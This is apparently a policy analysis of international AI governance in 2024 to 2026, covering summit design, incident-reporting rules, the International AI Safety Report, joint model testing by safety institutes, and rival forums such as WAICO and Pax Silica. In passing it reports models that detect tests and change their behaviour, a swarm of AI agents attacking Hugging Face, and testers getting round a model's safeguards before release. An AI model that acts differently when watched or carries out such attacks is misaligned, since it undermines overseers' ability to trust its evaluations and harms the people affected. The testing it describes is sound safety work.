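Governments have adopted only small parts of this plan. In July 2026, an update by Velasco and colleagues again recommended two tracks, a more durable secretariat and technical meetings. The hosts up to 2028 were known by then, which is close to the advance notice the memo recommended. But Switzerland was not among the 16 suggested members, so under the memo's rules it could not have bid to host the 2027 summit.

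### How a rule on incidents would pass through the tracks

Suppose the Track 1 countries wanted to warn one another of serious AI incidents. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body for the United States and China that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. With some invented details, a similar rule for the core group might develop like this:

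1. The steering committee adds incident reporting to the roadmap, and the three hosts agree to finish the rule within two summits.
2. At the interim meeting, officials, institute staff and company engineers draft a definition. It covers any event in which an advanced AI system helps cause serious harm across a border or acts outside its operator's control.
3. They try the definition on real cases. If it covered only misuse by criminals, it would miss the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because a swarm of OpenAI's own agents carried that out.
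4. They set a deadline of 72 hours and choose one office in each government to send and receive notices. A notice describes the harm and says whether it is continuing, but leaves out details that would help someone repeat it.
5. At the annual summit, the Track 1 leaders adopt the rule in a political declaration. The companies promise to inform their governments within 24 hours.
6. The secretariat keeps the list of contacts and organises a drill. A year later, the interim meeting compares the notices with incidents known from other sources, and the next host takes over the unfinished work.

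The deadline would make the rule fairly easy to check if governments published the dates of their notices. The word "serious" would cause more trouble, because a government embarrassed by one of its companies might decide that an incident was too small to report, and other governments might never find out.

The voting rule could also cause problems. If the core group required consensus, any one of the 16 could block the definition. If a simple majority were enough, nine members could adopt it without the United States or China, but those two could then ignore it.

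Godek and Elmgren base their proposal partly on an agreement under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides find the talks somewhat useful. Yet China cancelled a meeting under that agreement in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and the talks did not resume until 2024. As with the Nuclear Security Summits, a narrow agenda did not protect the forum from an unrelated dispute.

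American and Chinese officials discussed a notification system in September 2026. According to The Straits Times, one reason for doubt about it was the lack of private-sector involvement. The two-track design at least addresses this problem, since the companies would help write the rule and promise to supply the information.

### Inclusive, or only a second room?

The two-track design would include China as a full member of the group that discusses frontier AI. The existing network of safety institutes excludes China, and Velasco and colleagues warned that relying too heavily on it could discourage Beijing from taking part.

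The design benefits most other countries much less. Neither Brazil nor Kenya is on the Track 1 list. Brazil could reasonably claim a place under the criterion on regulation because, as Tewari and Hickok mention, it was drafting an AI law, and Kenya belongs to the network of safety institutes. Since only Track 1 members could host, rotation between regions would never bring a summit to Africa or Latin America unless Track 1 admitted a country from there.

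Track 2 would give these countries little power. The host would set the agenda, and either the host or a committee of Track 1 members would issue the invitations. The main subject would be the benefits of AI, so a country worried about frontier models helping criminals attack its banks would have no obvious place to raise the matter. In the incident example, that country might also receive no warning, even if the harm had occurred on its territory.

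The memo anticipates some of this, acknowledging that a select group might seem less legitimate and that interim meetings for the core countries could produce a "two-tiered system". It responds that a smaller group reaches results more effectively. That may be true, but it defends the exclusion without making the forum more inclusive, and Track 2 as proposed is still mostly a separate meeting.

A few changes would improve the forum without turning it into another universal assembly. The African Union could have a seat, as it does in the G20, and Latin American countries could choose a representative. The core group could publish its drafts for comment and promise to warn any country affected by an incident. These changes would take little effort and would make a reporting rule more useful. The most powerful countries would still have most of the influence, as they do in nearly every forum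 that deals with security.

### What the advocates predicted

Velasco and Ó hÉigeartaigh made several predictions. Some were cautious, so it helps to say in advance what would count as evidence for or against them.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A narrower focus makes American participation easier | The United States accepts specific promises on frontier safety that it would not accept in a broad forum | It refuses a text confined to frontier safety, or makes equally specific promises in a broad forum |
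| A major incident may make governments take the risks more seriously and lead to cooperation | Governments begin new talks after an incident and cite it as a reason | An incident leads to no new talks, or to accusations that stop existing ones |
| Rivals might begin by cooperating against misuse by third parties | The first American and Chinese agreement deals with criminals or terrorists | They agree first on something else, or fail to agree even on misuse |
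| A summit that mixes frontier safety with many other subjects waters down the results | A broad summit ends with vague promises on most subjects | A broad summit produces specific promises on frontier safety |
| Without a distinct purpose, the summits lose the most senior participants | Fewer leaders and chief executives attend as the agenda widens | Attendance by senior people stays the same or rises |

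The New Delhi summit gives some early evidence on the last two points. Its weak declaration is consistent with the warning about mixed agendas, though the organisers made little effort to revive Bletchley's goals. The evidence on attendance is mixed because the summit attracted many national leaders but apparently fewer of the officials and executives who make policy.

The Trump administration signed the New Delhi declaration, so its signature on a narrow forum's statement would no longer be enough to support the prediction about American participation. A stricter test is whether the administration would agree to something more specific in a narrow forum.

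Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote only that an incident "may" raise the salience of AI risks, which nobody can refute without setting a deadline. A year would be reasonable, since governments usually respond to a shock quickly or not at all. A test would also have to rule out other causes. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) had already called for new talks because of security concerns about Claude Mythos, a new Anthropic model. If governments were responding to what the latest models could do, they might have resumed talks even without an attack.

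## Scientific reports and joint testing between the summits, 2024 to 2026

Two technical bodies that grew out of the Bletchley and Seoul summits were already working on frontier safety while researchers debated whether it needed a separate forum. A group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio writes the International AI Safety Report, and the AI safety institutes of nine countries and the EU have a network for comparing how they test models. Both continued when the hosts in Paris and New Delhi turned to other subjects. They may have lasted because they were narrow, or simply because neither can require anything of a government or a company, so nobody had much reason to oppose them.

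### How scientists write the safety report

Each country invited to Bletchley, the EU, the OECD and the UN may each nominate one person to an expert advisory panel. The UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, gives the number of countries as 30. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, and Brazil and Chile nominated academics. China's first nominee was Yi Zeng, who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley.

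According to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, Bengio's team drafts the report with help from a secretariat inside Britain's AI Security Institute. The panel comments on the drafts. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) notes that the British government gave the chair full editorial control of the first edition. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), describes the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only". A nominee can ask for changes, but no government can veto a sentence. In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, representatives of 195 governments approve the summary line by line, and a full cycle takes five to seven years.

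Panel members who disagree with the report can publish a dissent. The Irish member did so in the interim edition of May 2024 because he found its general tone "excessively negative". The writers also record disagreement among scientists in the text itself. In January 2025 they wrote that some experts considered losing control of AI implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it less likely but serious enough to need attention. This is an honest account, but a minister could use it to justify inaction as easily as action.

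The first edition used only published sources, some of them not peer-reviewed, and could not include classified or proprietary data. It could therefore provide little information about unreleased models, which are the ones governments most need to know about.

### What the editions concluded, and who backed them

The first full edition sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It found that methods for reducing these risks existed but all had serious limits. After the writing was finished, OpenAI announced much better test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note about it before publication.

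A yearly report was too slow, so the team published an update on capabilities in October 2025 and another on safeguards in November. In an article about the October update, quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), its writers said the field was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report". Even with updates, the scientists can only describe what others have already published. The February 2026 edition could not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which came five months later.

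More than 100 experts contributed to that edition. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) states that several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An AI agent placed in the top 5 per cent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition. Some models could also detect tests and change their behaviour, which makes good test results weaker evidence of safety.

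The report covers a narrow set of AI systems but a fairly wide range of harms. The 2026 edition also covers deepfakes, job losses and psychological dependence on chatbots. According to the report, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, but adoption remained below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A summit on frontier safety might leave out most of these topics.

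The United States backed the 2025 edition but declined to back the 2026 one, as Bengio confirmed. The number of nominating countries fell from 30 to 29, with only the United States missing (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). China is still on the panel. The American decision is striking because the report recommends no policies and commits nobody to anything. Less than three weeks later, the same administration signed the New Delhi declaration, which avoided the subject of safety. The administration seems to have objected more to discussing safety, or to international bodies that assess it, than to any obligation.

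The other countries' backing also has limits, since nominating an expert does not mean a government accepts the findings. In its notice, Britain asks panel members to share and promote the report at home, but does not mention their governments acting on it.

### One scientific panel or two?

In August 2024, while the UN was still negotiating its own scientific panel, Pouget and colleagues argued that the world needed two reports. A UN report on both the benefits and the risks of AI would interest more governments, but those governments would take longer to write it and have more to argue about. A second report, on only the risks of advanced AI, could come out yearly and go into more technical depth. Running both from one organisation might make the second report slower and less independent.

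This is an argument for a narrow scope but not for a small membership. Pouget and colleagues wanted the second report to involve more countries than the British one. They also wanted it to have a permanent home, and suggested the network of institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council, but Britain still hosts the secretariat. They suggested that the two reports could share advisers or staff and have joint events, as long as neither slowed the other down.

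The General Assembly chose independent experts to write the UN report. Pouget and colleagues had wanted governments to help write it, as they do on climate change, because negotiating the text would give governments a stake in its findings. They warned that a UN panel run only by scientists might dilute the treatment of AI risks without gaining that political support. Scientists now write both reports, so the two overlap more than Pouget and colleagues intended.

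On the day of the UN panel's first assessment, Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, complained in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026) that such efforts had been "largely moving in isolation". She was also referring to a list of research priorities that scientists agreed in Singapore in 2025 and a forthcoming report on AI safety from the Global South. She wanted the UN's Global Dialogue to connect all these efforts, and the institutes to work with the UN panel on what to measure.

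Some duplication is useful, since two groups that reach the same conclusion separately are more convincing than one. But few people understand frontier models well enough to write these reports, and a small country's technology ministry may not have time to read them all. If the scientists defined a serious risk differently, officials could also mistake that for a disagreement about the evidence.

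### The institutes' network and its joint tests

The institutes launched their network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, building on a statement leaders had signed in Seoul. The network's founding text names ten members (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), and the United States was the first chair.

Most members advise and test but do not regulate. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), points out that the British, American and Japanese institutes have no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office is the exception because it also enforces the AI Act.

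By mid-2025 the members had carried out three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | What the institutes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented facts about a text it was given |
| Second, results published in June 2025 | Singapore | Two models that anyone can download | Safeguards in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu |
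| Third, July 2025 | Singapore on fraud and data leaks; the United Kingdom on cybersecurity | Both downloadable and closed models | AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools |

In the second exercise, the institutes used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. They found that safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The automated graders that judged the answers also worked better in some languages, so people had to check their judgments. An institute that tested only in English would have missed both problems. In the third exercise, the members were more interested in whether their methods worked than in how the models scored.

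Small differences in testing methods can greatly change a result. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of completing a cyberattack task on each independent attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 20 per cent, while one that allows ten and counts any success will report about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but a minister might think they described different models. The number of tasks also matters. With 100 tasks and a success rate near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so a small difference between two models may be due to chance.

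In February 2026 the members published their points of agreement in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, report how uncertain their results are, and describe their methods so that others can repeat them. They had not agreed on how much to disclose about dangerous capabilities, or on whether every test should start from a theory of how the capability could cause harm.

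That summer the network finished its first guidance document, which covers choosing tests, making results comparable and getting a model to perform at its full ability. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as support for third-party evaluators, who do not have to follow it. The network took about 20 months to produce it, which is slow for a group of ten that makes no binding rules. Members plan more guidance, particularly on agents, but do not seem to have published a fourth joint test before they met in Seoul in July 2026.

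The most sensitive testing has taken place outside the network. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together, and that August OpenAI and Anthropic promised the American institute access to models before and after release (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). These agreements were not legally binding. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and could usually get round its built-in safeguards. Such a finding is more immediately useful to a government than a test of a model that anyone can already download, but only two of the network's ten members took part.

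### New names and access to models

In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would focus on the most serious risks and no longer look at bias or freedom of speech. Cronica Web's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad 'despierta'*, a Spanish version of a press report, interprets the change partly as an attempt to please the Trump administration.

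The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year. In May 2026 its consortium of about 280 companies and other organisations also dropped "Safety" from its name, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, but one of the consortium's six new groups works on chemical and biological security. President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), and the institute then took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

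The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain would become its coordinator and described the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing. The founding text had said the network would help societies understand AI's risks and reduce harm, whereas the British minister now spoke of building trust and unlocking AI's benefits. American officials can defend "measurement" at home more easily than "safety", and the United States has stayed in the network, though better measurement does not oblige anyone to act on the results.

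Who controls the testing matters more than the names. In October 2026 the Trump administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. The move may help the testers influence decisions, but it would also bring them closer to politicians who want American companies to stay ahead. The agency also has a small yearly budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the British institute, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

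Britain has the money and the testers but depends on American companies for nearly all the leading models. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain until American authorities considered them secure. The administration reversed the policy in October after British lobbying, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said when asked how durable the new arrangement was that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

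### China beside the network

China had no obvious candidate to join the international network when the network began. A Chinese AI Safety Network of research organisations had a website in 2024, but Araujo and colleagues found little sign of government involvement and could not tell whether it did any work of its own. CnAISDA, which now represents China in talks with foreign institutes, brings together existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. It is closer to a coalition than to a government testing laboratory like Britain's.

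The Chinese state has a great deal of power over AI companies, but that power is spread among several agencies, including the internet regulator and the industry and science ministries. According to Delo, many of the most capable experts work in private research institutes that cannot require companies to hand over their best models. A foreign institute that wants to compare test results with China may therefore have to talk to one group about methods and another about access to models.

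Chinese testing is also stricter in some ways than testing in Britain or the United States. Most new models for the public must pass government tests before release (Chan 2026, *China is scared of AI*), while the British institute relies on companies' cooperation. But the Chinese government worries most about political content, psychological dependence and social instability. Authorities began building a new safety benchmark in July 2026, and the concerns Chen (2026) lists in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* include data leaks and hallucinations, which are more ordinary than catastrophic. Chan sees limited signs that Beijing is taking larger dangers, especially cyberattacks, more seriously.

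On 14 September 2026 China released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates its classification of risks and recommends safeguards. The next day its foreign ministry repeated that the UN should play the main role in governing AI, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). China might therefore not join the network even if invited, particularly if it were offered only the observer status that some American researchers have suggested for Chinese organisations.

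Scientists from China and the West work together outside the network. Chinese experts contribute to the International AI Safety Report, and researchers from China and the United States helped draw up the Singapore list of research priorities. According to The Straits Times, Washington proposed incident notices to Beijing in September, and these would also go through a separate channel. The network does not seem to have run any joint tests with a Chinese institute, though it tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese. Comparing methods for such tests would be a sensible place to start because it would reveal few secrets.

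### Narrow, or merely harmless?

Since February 2026, neither the scientific report nor the network has had the full support of both leading powers, so each meets half of the first test. China nominates an expert for the report but is outside the network, while the United States belongs to the network but no longer backs the report.

They do better on the next three. Outsiders can check whether a report, test or guidance document has appeared, and most of the promised work has. Both bodies have also survived changes of government in Britain and the United States. Their continuity still depends heavily on Britain, which coordinates the network and houses the scientific secretariat. A British government could weaken both bodies at once by cutting the institute's budget.

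Acceptance by outsiders is mixed. Researchers in poorer countries are preparing their own safety report, which may add knowledge the first one lacks but also suggests that they do not feel well represented. The network has the same ten members as in 2024. India announced its own AI safety institute in January 2025 but has not joined the network.

The UN panel makes it harder to attribute these results to a narrow scope, because its subject is much broader and it still published its first assessment about five months after the General Assembly appointed its members. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's work probably both appear quickly because scientists can finish a text without waiting for governments to approve it. Narrow scope may matter more for technical depth, since it is hard to imagine the UN's 193 members usefully discussing how many attempts to give a model in a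 cyber test.

The United States withdrew its backing from a report that imposed no obligations on it, so the lack of binding power does not fully explain the record either. The network may have kept American support because it offers a practical benefit. If ten governments accept similar tests, a company might not have to meet separate requirements for each government.

The quarrel over British access is the best evidence of what happens when technical work starts to affect a government's interests. Guidance on testing requires Washington to give up almost nothing, but early access to an unreleased model can reveal a company's secrets and a dangerous capability that the American government may want to keep to itself. The subject was as narrow as ever, and Britain was a close ally with the best-funded institute in the network, but it still had to ask the White House to change its mind.

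## Rival forums and what fragmentation costs, 2025 and 2026

The scientific report and the institutes' network are small parts of a crowded field. Between 15 June and 25 July 2026, G7 leaders met in France, the United States hosted its supply-chain partners in Washington, and the UN and its agencies held three meetings in Geneva. China then held an AI conference, a signing of the treaty for a new organisation, and several days of Asia-Pacific digital talks. The main forums active by late 2026 are listed below.

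| Forum | Convener | Members or participants | Subjects | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | A new host each time | Open; 87 countries on the New Delhi list | Broad since Paris | Signed in New Delhi | Signed in New Delhi |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | General Assembly | 40 experts; 193 states | All civilian AI | Opposed the panel, sent an adviser to the Dialogue | Supports both |
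| AI for Good and the WSIS Forum | The UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) and partners | Governments, companies and others | Development, standards, internet access | Company executives sit on a related commission | A state research academy takes part |
| G7 | Rotating; France in 2026 | Seven countries and the EU, plus guests | Child safety, supply chains, incidents | Member | Outside |
| G20 | Rotating; United States in 2026 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | The world economy, including AI | Member | Member |
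| APEC | Rotating; China in 2026 | 21 Pacific Rim economies | Trade and digital policy, including AI | Member | Member |
| BRICS | Rotating | Large emerging economies | Many, including AI | Outside | Member |
| OECD | Its own secretariat | Mostly high-income democracies | AI principles, data, definitions of incidents | Member | Outside |
| Network of AI institutes | Britain coordinates | Nine countries and the EU | Testing advanced AI | Member | Outside |
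| World AI Conference | China | Officials, companies and researchers | Industry, research, governance | Few large technology companies in 2026 | Host |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | 38 signatories | Access, training, standards, risks | Outside, but invited | Host |
| Pax Silica | United States | About 24 partners | Chips, minerals, energy, AI models | Convener | Outside |

The United States and China both have a place in the AI summits, the UN bodies, the ITU's meetings, the G20 and APEC, but all of these cover far more than frontier safety. The network of institutes is the only forum in the table limited to advanced AI, and China is not part of it. A forum on frontier safety that included both powers would therefore fill a gap, though it would also add to the number of forums.

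### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at Shanghai's annual AI conference in July 2025. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents it as a response to developing countries' calls to narrow the digital divide. Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, with the UN Secretary-General present, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The 2026 conference opened the next day and drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026).

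Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a project that tracks Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, lists the 37 signatories at that point in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Sixteen are in Asia (it counts Russia there), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, so WAICO includes many states that the first AI summit did not. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion in which speakers said the organisation was mostly for show and had few African participants. The claim about African participation was wrong, since ten of the first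 29 signatories were African.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article. The agreement covers only civilian AI and has four purposes: making AI available to all, expanding cooperation, narrowing the AI divide and addressing risks together. WAICO would match countries that need AI technology with suppliers, train officials and specialists, and align national strategies and technical standards. None of these purposes or activities is specific to frontier AI.

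The main decision-making body is a Council, which needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend, and 14 of them could pass a decision. (Magliveras says 13, which is just short of two-thirds.) China would have no formal veto, whereas any state can block a decision in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

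The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that WAICO could therefore begin with so few members that two make a quorum and one vote is enough to pass a decision. One vote would be enough only if the other member present did not vote, but he is right that three members would be a poor start for a body meant to be global.

China ratified first, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November. By then WAICO had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, but its foreign ministry still had to notify China, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества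 в области ИИ*, from the Russian business site Клерк.ру, dates the agreement's entry into force to 26 November, but gives the same date for the Russian decree. It probably confuses the two, since no third country seems to have announced a ratification.

WAICO appeals to poorer states because they want to build their own AI capacity. Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). In the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A narrow safety forum would therefore address many governments' second priority.

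### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025 to secure everything AI systems depend on, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. LatestLY's *US Forms Pax Silica with Allies* (2025) names seven founders: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* counts eleven. The group leaves China out, but the United States used a summit open to China to enlarge it. India joined on the sidelines of the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, as Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* reports.

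Ten more partners, including Germany and the EU, joined Pax Silica at its second summit in June 2026. Tanner and colleagues put the total at 24. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, though Taiwan had endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The founding declaration is not binding, and the initial funding is modest. In July the State Department planned three funding agreements of between $1 million and $50 million, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports that would speed up shipments of chips and minerals.

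The State Department says that Pax Silica is "not about isolating others", but its members intend to protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern". Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative, told the Hudson Institute that it was part of winning the AI race, which requires making American-led systems the global default. Beijing probably won't find the State Department's assurance more convincing than these aims.

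On 15 November 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reprints the State Department's announcement, the signatories call economic security "fundamental to national security" and set out a common understanding of the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect. They also resolved to set up working groups. The five proposed groups would cover policies that favour innovation, AI adoption in important industries, supply chains, secure trading hubs, and AI security and resilience.

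Fewer than half of Pax Silica's participants signed that day. Anews, citing the Financial Times, reported that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow within a week. Bean acknowledges the criticism that Pax Silica is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in leaving out Canada and Mexico, but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

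The declaration mainly protects the supplies and equipment that AI needs, which does little to make the models safe. Even the partners may have had other priorities. After the American government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many of them wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, according to participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise.

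### "Small cliques" and global governance

Chinese officials argue that the UN should be at the centre of AI governance because every state has a seat there, and they object to what they call small cliques. After the San Francisco Declaration, for example, Beijing complained about closed and exclusive groupings. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, makes the argument more fully. It argues that risks cross borders and that export controls and technology blockades leave less room for cooperation, and it recommends a framework for AI safety centred on the UN.

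Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-led the group behind that report, had also called for separate channels on safety and security after the Paris summit. The two positions are compatible if a small group does the detailed work and the UN gives everyone else a way to question it. But a UN-centred system would not remove the differences in countries' development, capacity and priorities that the report identifies as causes of fragmentation.

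China's own conduct complicates its argument for a "UN-centred" approach. WAICO is an independent organisation based in Shanghai, not a UN agency, although its agreement says it should promote convergence with the UN's work. Magliveras suggests that if WAICO wrote binding rules, the UN would find it hard to exclude it from later discussions. China would then arrive at the UN with dozens of states already supporting a text. This would not be improper, since the EU also brings its own law to international talks, but it would give China an advantage that the phrase "UN-centred" does not convey.

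*29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (The Next Web, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the United States rejects global governance of AI altogether and argued at the UN's Dialogue in July 2026 that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. There is a reasonable concern behind this position, because most members of a universal body build no frontier models and would bear little of the burden of restricting them. However, they would suffer from a disaster that those restrictions might have prevented.

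The United States and China each object mainly to forums where the other sets the agenda. The United States is open to international cooperation, and in June 2026 it persuaded 34 other states to sign a statement in favour of an approach to AI that encourages growth. China accepts groups in which it has the leading role, and in November its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO, as UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports. Beijing would probably see a new safety forum convened by Washington as a clique, and Washington would see one under the UN as global governance, so the two would probably have to convene it together.

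### How overlapping forums do harm

Forum shopping is hard to prove, even when there is reason to suspect it. In late June, the United States convened a summit for its own partners, which produced the American statement on growth. Less than two weeks later, it sent only a White House adviser to the UN's Dialogue, where every country could discuss the same questions. It may simply have preferred its own event. But a powerful state that can get the text it wants from its partners has less reason to compromise with other countries.

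Forums can also use the same words for different things. The San Francisco signatories write "super intelligence" where most governments would write "artificial intelligence", while many researchers reserve the term for machines far more capable than people. A foreign official could easily misunderstand what a working group on "SI security" is for. The definition of an incident matters more in practice. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite an OECD monitor that recorded about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. A government that warned its neighbours about every incident in 2024 would have sent more than 21 notices a day, whereas one that counted only deaths might have sent very few. Participants in the July discussion feared that different reporting methods would make countries' figures impossible to compare.

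Forums also repeat one another's work. In July 2026 an ITU workshop in Geneva covered benchmarks for AI systems, and a Chinese state academy launched an initiative there to pool methods and resources for testing models. The network of institutes, which had just finished its own guidance on testing, met in Seoul the same month. When the same few specialists have to work on a second set of guidelines, they have less time for testing.

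Small delegations cannot attend everything. On 7 July 2026 the UN's Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and the WSIS Forum, a UN meeting on the information society, were all under way in Geneva. Holding them together saved on flights, but one official could not attend all three at once. Kenya had even more to cover that summer: it was a guest of the G7 in Évian, had a seat at the Dialogue, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai and belonged to the network that met in Seoul. A ministry with two AI specialists would have had to send generalists to some of those meetings, and they could listen but probably not negotiate over technical wording.

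Another harm from rival blocs is that states may judge a proposal by its sponsor. None of the ten San Francisco signatories was among the 37 states that had signed the WAICO agreement by August. BRICS, which includes China and India, is also divided. Seven members have signed the WAICO agreement, while India and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration. Participants in the July discussion warned that Pax Silica and WAICO together could make AI governance look like a contest between two sides. They also thought the United States and China might adopt separate standards for AI agents, in which case a test result from one bloc might mean little in the other.

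The blocs are not sealed, however. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July.

Finally, old commitments are easy to lose track of when each forum keeps its own records. Governments cannot easily find out everything they have promised about AI, and it is even harder for voters. In May 2026 the G7 countries updated the Hiroshima Process framework, which companies use to report on their AI safety practices. A month later G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at Évian, and none mentioned the process. The UN has a similar weakness. Its scientific panel has a three-year term, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue that is supposed to discuss the panel's findings. Private groups such as METR, not governments, did most of the public checking of the promises companies made in Seoul.

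### The case for several bodies

Some political scientists think a regime complex, a set of loosely linked bodies, can work better than a single comprehensive institution. Robert Keohane and David Victor argued this about climate change in 2011. They thought that such bodies could suit different problems and adapt to new information more easily, especially when governments' interests diverge and nobody knows which policy will work.

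AI fits that description fairly well. The Seoul summit tried company safety frameworks, the institutes tried joint tests, and the EU tried a legal code. If a central body had chosen a single method in 2023, it might have chosen badly, and there would have been no alternative to compare it with.

States can also join only the parts they accept. If countries had been required to join both the scientific report and the institutes' network or neither, each of the two would probably have lost the only leading power that still supports it.

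Having several forums also provides some insurance, though less than it may seem. If three forums each had a 30 per cent chance of producing a working rule on incidents, and those chances were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent.

But all three need some cooperation between Washington and Beijing, so their chances are not independent. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that relations collapse and all three fail, and that otherwise each has a 60 per cent chance of success. Each forum's overall chance is still 30 per cent, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or about 47 per cent. Adding more such forums cannot raise it above 50 per cent.

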